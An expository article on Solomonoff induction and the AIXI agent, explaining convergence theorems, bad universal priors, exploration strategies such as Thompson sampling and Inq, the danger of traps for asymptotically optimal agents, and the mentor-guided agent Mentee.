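# Solomonoff Induction and Why a Universal Predictor Is Not Enough for a Robust Agent

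## The universal predictor and the agent built on it

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting the next item in a sequence of observations. It considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far, gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and combines their predictions according to those weights. Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964. In 1978 he proved that its predictions converge to the correct probabilities for any source of data whose probabilities an algorithm can compute. No computer can carry out the method in full, so practical methods can only approximate it.

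In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff induction with a rule for choosing actions. The result, AIXI, is a theoretical agent that takes the actions promising the most reward, averaged over all the environments that programs can describe. Its admirers regard it as a definition of ideal intelligent behaviour, while its critics accept the theorems but doubt that an agent in the real world faces the problem they address. The critics argue that an agent built on this kind of prediction would go wrong even with unlimited computing speed and memory, because a real agent acts on its surroundings, is part of them, and can be damaged or altered by them. Judging that objection requires knowing exactly what the theorems guarantee and under which conditions.

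### Predicting a sequence

A predictor receives its observations as a string of bits, x₁x₂x₃ and so on. A temperature log or a camera's output becomes such a string once encoded, so working with bits loses little generality. After t bits, the predictor must output a probability that bit t + 1 will be a 1.

A probability measure μ over sequences does this job. It assigns to each finite string x the probability μ(x) that the sequence begins with x. The empty string gets probability 1, and the two possible continuations of a string share its probability between them:

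μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x)

The probability that a 1 follows x is μ(1 | x) = μ(x1) / μ(x). For a fair coin, every string of t bits has probability 2^(−t), so this prediction is always one half. For a source that prints 010101 without end, every beginning of that sequence has probability 1 and all other strings have probability 0.

A forecaster who does not know the source can list candidate measures, give each candidate ν a positive prior weight w(ν), and predict with the mixture ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x). After each new bit, the forecaster applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each candidate's weight by the probability it gave that bit and then rescaling the weights to sum to 1. If the true source is on the list, the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities. Statisticians call this condition realizability, while game theorists usually say that the prior contains a grain of truth.

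The method therefore depends on which candidates are on the list. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) contrasts it with the view of many Bayesian philosophers and machine-learning theorists that no prior is universal, because every prior expresses assumptions, and assumptions that help in some worlds hurt in others. Solomonoff's reply was to include every candidate that an algorithm could compute. This still assumes that nature is computable, which is far weaker than the assumptions statisticians usually make. Nature might not be computable, though, and it is hard to see how anyone would find out.

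### Programs as hypotheses

Defining "every candidate" precisely requires a machine that runs programs. A monotone Turing machine is convenient for this. It reads its input tape once, from left to right, and writes its output tape the same way, so it can never change a bit it has written. Some monotone machines are universal. Given a code for any other monotone machine T, followed by T's input, a universal Turing machine (UTM) produces the same output as T, much as an interpreter runs programs written in a programming language. The code for T must mark its own end so that the UTM can tell where T's input begins.

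Once a UTM is fixed, the Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million 1s has a tiny complexity, because a program needs only a loop and the number one million. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million, since no description is much shorter than a list of the outcomes. The complexity K(μ) of a source μ is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. Although the quantity is named after Andrey Kolmogorov, Solomonoff introduced it first, as an auxiliary concept in developing his prior, according to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*. Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin later arrived at it independently.

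There is a complication, which looks like a technicality but turns up again whenever the question is what an agent can believe about its own end. Some programs stall. A program may print 0110 and then compute for ever without printing anything more. Feed random bits to a machine with such programs and some probability goes missing at each stalled string, so the equation above weakens to an inequality:

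ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x)

A function that satisfies this and gives the empty string a probability of at most 1 is a semimeasure. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) mention that the missing probability can be read as the chance that the world ends or the agent dies, but they treat it mainly as a technical trick.

No algorithm can rule out the stalling programs in advance, because that would solve the halting problem, which is to determine which programs ever finish. But an algorithm can run all programs side by side, a few more steps of each at every round, and add up the weights of those that have so far printed a string beginning with x. The running total climbs towards the true value and never passes it, though nobody can tell how far it still has to go. Functions that can be approximated from below in this way are called lower semicomputable.

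Sterkenburg explains that allowing semimeasures avoids a diagonal argument. Suppose an algorithm could list all the computable functions that always return an answer, as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Then the function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable and always return an answer, yet it would differ from every function on the list. So no algorithm can list all these functions, and the same reasoning shows that none can list all computable measures. If functions are allowed to return no answer, the contradiction disappears because fₙ(n) may have no value, and an algorithm can list all the functions by listing all programs. Similarly, an algorithm can list all lower semicomputable semimeasures, and a suitable mixture of everything on that list is itself on the list.

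### The universal prior in two forms

Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, assigned prior probabilities to sequences according to the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine print them. The paper contained few rigorous results, and Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, supplied the firm mathematical footing around 1970. In the modern version the universal prior of a string x is

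M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the minimal programs p for x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. A program counts as minimal if its output begins with x and the machine has read exactly p, no less and no more, at the moment it writes the last bit of x. This condition stops the sum from counting a program again each time someone adds irrelevant bits to its end. The weights have a simple meaning. If a coin decides every bit on the input tape, the chance that the tape starts with p is 2^(−ℓ(p)), so M(x) is the chance that a UTM running random code prints something that begins with x.

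The other form is a Bayesian mixture over all lower semicomputable semimeasures ν:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x)

The sum over programs and the mixture over semimeasures agree up to a constant factor. We can group the programs in M by how they begin. Those that begin with the code for a machine T then supply T with random bits. Together they contribute the probability that T prints x, multiplied by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of T's code. The sum over programs is therefore already a mixture over semimeasures.

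The grouping also shows how deterministic programs can model a noisy world. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, distinguish programs that fully determine their output from "samplers", which read a description of a probabilistic model and then use the rest of the input as coin flips. They proved that under mild conditions any computable Bayesian model, with a continuous range of parameters and a prior over them, corresponds to one fixed sampler, so the whole model, including its prior, is one hypothesis in the sum. M's encoding of the data is therefore at most a constant number of bits longer than the model's, however much data arrives.

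As before, the predicted probability that a 1 follows the string x is M(1 | x) = M(x1) / M(x). *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes the procedure for deterministic programs. After each observation, the predictor discards every program that printed the wrong bit or failed to print one. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is then the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that print a 1 next.

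A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose that only three programs agree with the data so far, and that their lengths are 3, 5 and 8 bits. (On a real UTM infinitely many would agree, most of them long and nearly weightless.)

| Program length | Prior weight | Posterior weight | Next bit it prints | Posterior after a 1 arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 = 32/256 | 32/41 ≈ 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
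| 5 bits | 1/32 = 8/256 | 8/41 ≈ 0.20 | 1 | 8/9 ≈ 0.89 |
| 8 bits | 1/256 | 1/41 ≈ 0.02 | 1 | 1/9 ≈ 0.11 |

Before the next bit arrives, the predictor gives a 1 a probability of 9/41, or about 0.22. When a 1 arrives, the predictor permanently eliminates the shortest program, which predicted a 0, and the 5-bit program's weight rises to 0.89. The odds between the two remaining programs stay at 8 to 1 because both predicted the bit equally well. Those odds come from their difference in length and will stay the same until the programs disagree about a bit.

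### The convergence theorem

The theorem of 1978 is the main reason for taking any of this seriously. Let a computable measure μ generate the data. At each step, take the difference between the probability that M gives to a 1 and the probability that μ gives to it, and square it. Then add up the expected values of these squares over the whole infinite future. In the form found in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, the theorem puts a ceiling on the total:

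Σₜ E[(M(1 | x₁…xₜ) − μ(1 | x₁…xₜ))²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ)

This is exact for the mixture form of the prior and holds up to an additive constant for the sum over programs. Since ln 2 / 2 is about 0.347, the expected total squared error for a source whose shortest description takes 1,000 bits is at most about 347. An error of 0.1 in a probability adds 0.01 to this total, so the expected number of steps at which the prediction is off by 0.1 or more is at most about 35,000, however long the sequence runs. Because an infinite sum of non-negative terms can be finite only if the terms shrink to zero, the predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

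The proof is short and worth following, because almost all of it rests on a single fact. M is a sum of non-negative terms, and one of those terms belongs to the true source. So M can never fall below that term:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x), for every string x

This property, called dominance, implies that ln(μ(x) / M(x)) ≤ K(μ) ln 2. Averaging the left-hand side over the strings of length n that μ generates gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between μ and M, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. This divergence is therefore at most K(μ) ln 2 for every n. Because μ(x) and M(x) are each products of one-step predictions, taking the logarithm splits the divergence into a sum of expected contributions, one per step. By Pinsker's inequality, the squared difference between the probabilities that μ and M assign to a 1 at each step is at most half the divergence between their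 predictions at that step. Summing the expected squared differences over all steps gives the bound.

Some works give a larger constant. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), for example, gives K(μ) ln 2 rather than half that, because it counts the error on both symbols, 0 and 1. It also bounds the sum of the unsquared errors for a deterministic source, where the amounts by which the predictor's probability for the correct bit falls short of 1 add up to at most K(μ) ln 2, or about 693 for a 1,000-bit program.

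Dominance gives a second guarantee, which doesn't assume that a true source generated the data. Define a predictor's loss at each step as minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. On every sequence, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis ν in it by at most K(ν) bits. A forecaster whose computable method is 1,000 bits long can therefore beat the universal predictor by at most 1,000 bits in total, however long the sequence.

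The theorem limits the total error but not when the errors occur. *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (Solomonoff, 2008) gives the example of a system that answers algebra questions until its errors are small, then suddenly gets questions about linguistics. Its errors jump. This is consistent with the theorem, because a source that can answer questions on both subjects has a much longer description than one that can answer only algebra questions, and a longer description raises the limit on total error. The system had not yet reached that limit when the subject changed. A late error is no worse than an early one for a system that only predicts, but it may be worse for an agent if it comes at a bad moment.

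Sterkenburg doubts the common claim that these results vindicate Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations, and the proof supports him. Convergence follows from dominance, which requires only that the true source has some positive weight. Any other positive weights would also give convergence, with a different constant. Short programs start with more weight, so the bound is smaller for simple sources, but the theorem does not establish that the world favours such sources.

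### The choice of machine, and why no computer can run the predictor

Program length depends on the machine. A language with a built-in command for printing the digits of π makes π cheap, and a language without one makes it dearer. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that

K on U ≤ K on V + c, for every object,

where c is about the length of a program that makes U imitate V. An interpreter of 500 bits therefore adds at most about 173 to the bound on squared error, and convergence is untouched.

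The constant can be large, however. For any two machines fixed in advance, the difference in complexity per bit vanishes as the data grow. But Sterkenburg points out that if the data are fixed first, the difference between two machines chosen afterwards can be arbitrarily large. For example, one can always design a universal machine on which a one-bit program outputs the text of a particular novel. Solomonoff saw this freedom as an advantage because researchers can speed up learning by building what they already know about a subject into the machine, as short definitions of useful concepts. That is reasonable for prediction, since a poor choice of machine adds only a fixed amount of error, which the predictor eventually overcomes with more data. Leike and Hutter found no such protection for AIXI, which misbehaves drastically under some choices of machine.

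The other famous limitation is that the predictor is not computable, and no predictor that learns every computable sequence can be. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the essential argument in 1963, against Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the predictor assigns a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns to predict it.

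Approximating M from below does not give a way to approximate its predictions from below. A prediction is a ratio, M(x1) / M(x), and its estimate falls when the estimate of the denominator rises, so successive estimates can go up as well as down. Sterkenburg proves that no other method of approximation from below would work either. If one did, an algorithm could write 1s until the rising estimate for "another 1 comes next" passed one half, then write a 0 and start again. Each wait would end, because a sequence that continues with 1s forever is computable and M's predictions converge on it. The result would be a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s to which the predictor gave a probability below one half, which contradicts the convergence theorem. The predictions are still limit computable, meaning that an algorithm exists whose estimates eventually settle on the right value, but nothing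 indicates when they have done so.

Anyone who needs a prediction by a deadline has to stop the estimates at some point. If the stopping rule is computable, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Sterkenburg concludes that the ideal is not "within reach" in the way its advocates suggest. The advocates answer that an unreachable standard can still rank the methods people use. Later critics accept this and ask whether universal induction is the right standard for an agent.

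### AIXI

Hutter's agent is a reinforcement learning agent, which learns from rewards by trial and error. At each step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. A history is the record of actions and percepts up to some point, and a policy is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history.

A hypothesis is now an environment, a program that takes the agent's actions as input and returns percepts. Leike and Hutter write ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) for the probability that environment ν gives to these percepts when the agent performs these actions. The double bar has a purpose. The actions are inputs from outside, and ν assigns them no probability at all. Environments must also be chronological, meaning that a percept may depend on past actions and never on future ones. Hutter's universal prior covers all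 lower semicomputable environments of this type, with the familiar weights:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

As with sequences, an equivalent form sums 2^(−ℓ(p)) over the programs p that return these percepts when they receive these actions.

Planning works backwards from the end of the agent's life, say at step m. Write h for the history so far. The value of taking action a is the expected reward from the next percept plus the value of the best that can follow it, and the value of a history is that of its best action:

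Q(h, a) = Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) · [r + V(hae)]

V(h) = maxₐ Q(h, a), with V = 0 after step m

Here e runs over the possible percepts, r is the reward contained in e, hae is the history h extended by the action a and the percept e, and ξ(e | h, a) is the updated mixture's probability for e. AIXI is defined as the agent that takes the action with the highest Q. A more general version weights rewards by a discount factor that declines over time, so that the total value stays finite even if the agent runs forever.

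AIXI explores only when doing so raises its expected total reward. Suppose that two hypotheses remain, with weights 0.8 and 0.2, and that the agent can pull one of two levers at each step. Under both hypotheses, the left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The right lever always gives 0 under the more likely hypothesis and 1 under the other. With two steps left, pulling left twice yields 1.0. Trying the right lever first and then choosing the better one yields only 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 on average, so AIXI pulls left both times. It never learns what the right lever does, but this is the correct choice given its beliefs. With ten steps left, always pulling left yields 5.0, while trying the right lever first yields 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.6 on average, so AIXI tries it. AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration because the expected reward already includes the value of what it would learn.

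The length of the planning window is arbitrary, and an odd choice can make the agent behave strangely. Soares describes an agent that always looks exactly h steps ahead and has a button that reduces its reward by 1 when pressed, adds 10 after h steps, and subtracts 100 on the step after that. Even after learning exactly how the button works, the agent keeps pressing it forever, because the penalty always lies just beyond the window.

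Planning makes the computability problem worse. Leike (2016) proved in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that AIXI is not even limit computable, although limit computable agents can come within any fixed margin of its expected reward. There are also computable variants of AIXI that limit the length and running time of the programs they consider.

Along with the agent comes a yardstick. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 that intelligence is an "agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned the phrase into a formula. Take the expected total reward V(π, ν) that a policy π earns in environment ν, and average over environments with the universal weights:

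Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) V(π, ν)

AIXI has the highest possible score, which follows almost immediately from the definitions. AIXI and Υ use the same prior, and expected reward under a mixture of environments equals the weighted sum of the expected rewards in each. Υ(π) is therefore the expected reward of π under ξ, which AIXI maximises by definition, so the top score matters only to someone who already accepts that Υ measures the right thing.

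Soares rejects the formula but grants that if a real agent faced the problem that Hutter formalised, building a generally intelligent machine would reduce to approximating AIXI.

### The claim that this is not enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger and Nate Soares, all associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, have argued that Solomonoff induction is an inadequate basis for a robust agent, one that succeeds across many environments and survives changes to itself. Their objection applies even with unlimited computing power, so a better approximation of AIXI, the ideal agent built on Solomonoff induction, would not answer it.

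Guarantees about prediction do not carry over to action. The 1978 theorem concerns a predictor whose guesses don't affect the sequence, whereas an agent's actions determine which percepts it will ever see. Leike and Hutter state that AIXI learns on-policy, which means it comes to predict correctly the value of the actions it takes but not, in general, the value of those it doesn't take.

The agent's hypotheses do not include the agent itself. Each environment in the mixture is a separate process, connected to the agent only through an input and an output channel. A real agent is an embedded agent, a physical part of the world that the world itself computes, and it has to reason about something larger than itself.

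An agent's beliefs and goals should be about the world rather than its own observations. Solomonoff induction gives weight to programs that predict the agent's input, and AIXI's goal is to maximize a reward it receives as part of that input. Soares argues that what people want from an agent mostly concerns what happens in the world, whether or not the agent observes it.

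## Why accurate prediction does not guarantee good action

Hutter designed AIXI for problems in which the agent is separate from its environment, has one channel for actions and another for percepts, and receives a reward that measures exactly what it ought to achieve. AIXI should be at its best under these conditions, but even then it is not guaranteed to succeed across many environments, because its actions determine what evidence it gets.

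### What AIXI learns and what it never finds out

AIXI has a convergence guarantee like the predictor's, but it is on-policy, meaning it covers only the actions AIXI takes. In every environment that its mixture includes, AIXI's estimate of its future reward converges to the true value with probability 1. The argument behind the predictor's convergence bound also applies here because a fixed policy and an environment together generate a single sequence of actions and percepts. That sequence may contain no evidence about the actions AIXI avoids, so its beliefs about those actions (its off-policy beliefs) can stay as wrong as they were at the start.

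*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example of a Bayesian agent that stops exploring. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky action gives a reward of 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the risky action always giving 0, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting step i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. It discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, on a scale where a reward of 1 forever has a value of 1.

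At step 0 there is a 1/4 chance that the risky action already pays. The agent could try it once, keep to it if it pays and otherwise play safe from then on. The expected value of this plan is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

which beats the 0.5 from playing safe all along, so the agent explores early in its life. Now suppose that it tries the risky action at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100 and raises the probability of "never" to 102/103. Another attempt would cost the agent one step's reward if the risky action never pays, so it is worth at most

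102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than 0.5. The agent never tries again. A failure at any later step has the same effect, so the agent makes only finitely many attempts. If the risky action starts to pay after the last of them, the agent collects 0.5 per step forever when it could have had 1. Its predictions about the safe action are correct the whole time.

Asymptotic optimality is a standard for long-run success that allows early mistakes. It is defined by the gap, at each step, between the highest value that any policy could still achieve from the current history and the value that the agent's policy will achieve. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if this gap shrinks to zero with probability 1 in every one of them, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's running average shrinks to zero in every one. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010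 that AIXI does not meet even the weak standard in the class of all computable environments, as Leike and Hutter report. In the example, the gap stays at 0.5, so the agent meets neither standard.

As with the two levers, the agent chose correctly given its beliefs. Its success therefore depends heavily on the prior, and a prior over all computable environments depends on the choice of universal machine.

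### Priors that decide what the agent does

Leike and Hutter studied how much harm a bad choice of universal Turing machine can cause. A universal prior only has to give some positive weight to every lower semicomputable environment. A prior therefore stays universal if we add a large extra weight to one chosen environment and scale down the rest.

The first construction, the indifference prior, applies to an agent that lives for m steps and has two possible actions, 0 and 1. It starts with an ordinary universal machine U and builds a new machine that treats the first m bits of every program as a mask. The new machine flips the agent's action at each step where the mask has a 1 (an XOR), then runs the rest of the program on U with the altered actions. The new machine is still universal, because a mask of all 0s leaves the actions unchanged.

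Every mask has the same weight, 2^(−m). For a lifetime of two steps, if the agent plays 01, the four masks turn its actions into 01, 00, 11 and 10. If it plays 11, the masks produce 11, 10, 01 and 00, which are the same four sequences. The probability of any series of percepts is therefore the same whatever the agent does. All policies have equal expected reward, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

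This machine is contrived, since all its programs are longer than m bits and m has to match the agent's whole lifetime. Leike and Hutter point out that prediction has a similar weakness, because a predictor has no useful guarantee for the first m bits if the shortest program for the data is longer than m bits.

The dogmatic prior does not require such a limit on the agent's lifetime. It can be built from any computable policy π, however foolish. Every environment has a twin that returns the same percepts as long as the agent follows π. Once the agent departs from π, the twin gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call "hell". The twins are legitimate hypotheses because π is computable. In Leike's thesis, the original mixture keeps a share ε of the total weight and the twins receive the remaining 1 − ε.

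Let ε be 0.01, and let π be a policy that the agent expects to earn 0.5 per step.

| Hypotheses | Weight | Reward per step for following π | Most the agent could earn per step by deviating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mixture | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Twins with hell | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both together | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

The agent expects a reward of 0.5 from following π and at most 0.01 from deviating, so it keeps to π, even if any other policy would earn the maximum reward. While it follows π, the original mixture and the twins give the same probability to every percept, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds at 99 to 1. A single positive reward after a deviation would permanently refute the twins, but the agent would consider deviating only if its expected reward from π fell to about 0.01.

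Leike and Hutter apply this to a task in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 for each mistake. If the policy π gets every third bit right, a prior that is dogmatic about π makes AIXI get only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing at random. Because AIXI learns on-policy, it learns to predict which of its answers will earn no reward, but it still gives them. The same construction can trap AIXI in any loop, or on any lever of a gambling machine, that gives some reward on average.

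There are exceptions. An agent that looks only one step ahead succeeds at prediction tasks because it gives little weight to a punishment that lasts forever. A Bayesian agent that becomes increasingly far-sighted is also strongly asymptotically optimal in ergodic Markov decision processes, where the next percept depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can always get from any state to any other.

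The same change of machine hardly harms a predictor, though it may make the agent lose half of the available reward at every step, forever. The original mixture keeps a hundredth of its weight, so no hypothesis's weight falls by more than a factor of 100. By the dominance argument, the predictor's total loss rises by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, and the bound on its total squared error rises by about 2.3.

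One response is to exclude strange machines. Hutter suggested requiring a short interpreter between the chosen machine and a reference machine. But Leike and Hutter calculated that a machine with a dogmatic prior needs only about log₂(1/ε) bits to imitate the reference machine, which is 7 bits here. The interpreter in the other direction must contain a description of π, which is very short if π is "always take the first action". A limit on interpreter length would therefore not exclude machines with simple dogmatic priors. It also would not determine which reference machine to use. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to identify natural machines by how easily universal machines simulate one another, but found that the probability distribution he needed does not exist.

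Computable versions of AIXI have a further weakness. Hutter's AIXItl searches for proofs, up to a fixed length, that a program never overestimates the reward its policy will earn. It then follows the proven program with the highest estimate. Leike constructed a universal machine that also searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If the machine found one, it would make every program output an impossibly high estimate. Assuming the axioms are consistent, the search never succeeds and the machine behaves normally. But Gödel showed that such axioms cannot prove their own consistency, so AIXItl, reasoning from these axioms, can never verify any program and has none to follow.

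### What remains of AIXI's optimality

Legg and Hutter's intelligence score Υ also depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, and AIXI is guaranteed the highest score only when the agent and the score use the same machine. If a dogmatic prior keeps the agent following a terrible policy, its score measured with an ordinary machine can be arbitrarily close to the minimum.

An agent's score also depends on how the environments are weighted. Suppose the score gives a weight of 0.999 to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also prove that for every computable policy, including "do nothing", and any chosen margin, there is a universal machine whose weights bring the policy's score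 within that margin of the maximum.

Discounting makes the score easier to game because the score then depends mainly on an agent's early rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy can copy AIXI's choices for the first 44 steps from a lookup table, repeat one action forever after that, and still score within 0.01 of AIXI.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal for every choice of universal Turing machine, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter proved that every other policy is Pareto optimal too.

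Their proof is by contradiction. Suppose that another policy did at least as well as π in every environment and better in one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history h that both can reach. Consider an environment that returns the percepts in h, one after another, and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent's next action is the one π takes, and 0 forever otherwise. π earns more reward than the other policy in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program needs to store only one finite history and one action. Leike later extended the result to policies that choose at random.

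Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no non-trivial optimality property that is independent of the choice of universal Turing machine. Their bad priors are worst cases, so their results do not show that AIXI would act badly with a machine someone would actually choose. But the results do rule out an invariance theorem for AIXI like the one that limits how much the choice of machine affects a predictor.

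### Making the agent explore

Leike and Hutter blame the failures on a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting reward early, when it still relies on its prior, so it may never gather the data that would correct the prior. Other designs therefore add an incentive to explore.

One approach is optimism, in which the agent acts as if the most favourable hypothesis it still considers plausible were true. If that hypothesis is right, the agent does well. Otherwise, the agent receives less reward than the hypothesis predicted, which is evidence against the hypothesis. Peter Sunehag and Hutter proved in 2012 that such agents are asymptotically optimal, but only in a restricted set of environments.

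An agent can also seek knowledge by choosing the actions that it expects to change its beliefs the most. It cannot predict the direction of the change, since otherwise it would already have updated its beliefs, but it can predict that an experiment will be informative. BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, behaves like AIXI until the expected information from a burst of exploration exceeds a threshold, which falls over time. It is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, whichever universal machine defines its prior.

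William Thompson proposed Thompson sampling in 1933 for choosing between uncertain options. The agent draws one environment at random, with probabilities equal to its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that environment. It draws again after enough time to cover most of the reward it cares about. This method would soon correct the dogmatic agent's beliefs. Each draw has a one in a hundred chance of selecting an environment from the original mixture, so the agent would take about a hundred draws on average to act as if deviating were safe. The first positive reward after a deviation would then rule out the twins.

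*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proved that a Thompson sampling agent's expected gap from the optimum shrinks to zero. The true environment never loses all its probability, so the agent keeps drawing it and learning what the best policy for it achieves. If a false hypothesis predicts a better result, the agent eventually draws that hypothesis too and tests the prediction. The theorem concerns the average over possible histories and does not guarantee that the gap closes permanently in any particular one.

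Strong asymptotic optimality requires an agent's value to converge to the optimal value. In 2015, Leike and Hutter listed this as impossible, citing a 2011 theorem, but that theorem covers only deterministic policies. A deterministic agent has to make long exploratory detours repeatedly, and its value drops each time. An agent that explores at random, say with probability 1/t at step t, can explore infinitely often while its chance of exploring at any given step approaches zero.

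*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) uses this freedom to design Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length m, which are the m-step plans from which it expects to learn the most. It takes the next action of an expedition with probability proportional to the expected information, up to a cap of 1/(m²(m + 1)), which keeps the total probability of exploring from exceeding 1. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected reward, as AIXI would. Inq chooses at random again at each step, so it completes an m-step expedition only if it chooses that expedition m times in a row.

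The proof relies on Inq's prior leaving only a finite amount of information to gain. The expected information from every expedition therefore falls to zero, and Inq explores less and less. The expected information from an expedition equals the prediction error Inq expects on it. Once even the most informative plan of a given length would yield no new information, Inq can predict the results of all plans of that length, including those it never follows, and choose the best. The theorem requires a limit on how far-sighted Inq becomes.

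### Why thorough explorers fall into traps

Inq's guarantee compares the agent with the best policy available from its current situation. An agent that has fallen into an inescapable pit therefore counts as optimal if none of its actions there can improve the outcome. Leike and Hutter had already noted that BayesExp must sometimes take actions that, by its own predictions, are very likely to reduce its reward or be dangerous.

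In the paper that describes the agent that stops exploring, Cohen and colleagues proved that the danger is general. If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then for any event, such as the agent's destruction, with probability 1 the event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value never approaches the maximum. For all the asymptotically optimal agents known in 2020, the result holds even without this assumption.

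The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying every sequence of actions in any situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent carries out a certain sequence in such a situation only 50 times in its whole life. A second environment could match the true one until the agent carries out the sequence for the 51st time, and then give the maximum reward forever. This environment is computable if the true one is, and the agent's history fits both equally well. In the second environment, the agent misses a permanent maximum reward at every opportunity, so it is not asymptotically optimal. Since it has to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, it must make the 51st attempt. The same reasoning requires a 52nd attempt, and so on without end.

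If one of these sequences has a probability of at least 0.01 of destroying the agent at each attempt, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1 per cent, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. It can avoid eventual destruction only if such opportunities stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call the agent "incapacitated" in that case, because in the real world an agent that cannot harm itself can do little else. But the formal condition also covers a world in which the danger has gone away. The theorem gives no time limit for either outcome, so an agent that runs for a finite time might stop before either occurs.

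Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem of traps by assuming that environments are ergodic, so that an agent can recover from every mistake. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues also relied on a recoverability assumption to prove that Thompson sampling has sublinear regret, which means that its average loss per step, compared with the best policy from the beginning, tends to zero. No agent can guarantee this where traps exist. Cohen and colleagues compare the ergodicity assumption with the common assumption that measurement noise follows a bell curve. An algorithm that wrongly assumes bell-curve noise often does only slightly worse, but one that ignores the possibility of irreversible mistakes may fail catastrophically.

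A member of Cohen's team recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent would eventually have to jump. AIXI may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, which Cohen and colleagues call reasonable. AIXI is not asymptotically optimal because it can stop exploring in this way, but stopping can also help it survive.

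They propose a more modest agent, Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so, and otherwise takes the action with the highest expected reward. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor and stops asking for help, but unlike an asymptotically optimal agent, it is not guaranteed to approach the best achievable performance. In a simple simulated environment with a trap, Mentee outperformed both its weak mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. Its safety depends on having a mentor who already avoids disastrous actions in its environment, though the mentor need not recognise them as disastrous.

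### AIQI, a universal agent without a model of the world

All these agents keep hypotheses about the environment and use them to plan. Most practical reinforcement learning methods instead learn directly how much reward tends to follow each action. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presented AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), the first agent of this type with a proof of near-optimality in general environments.

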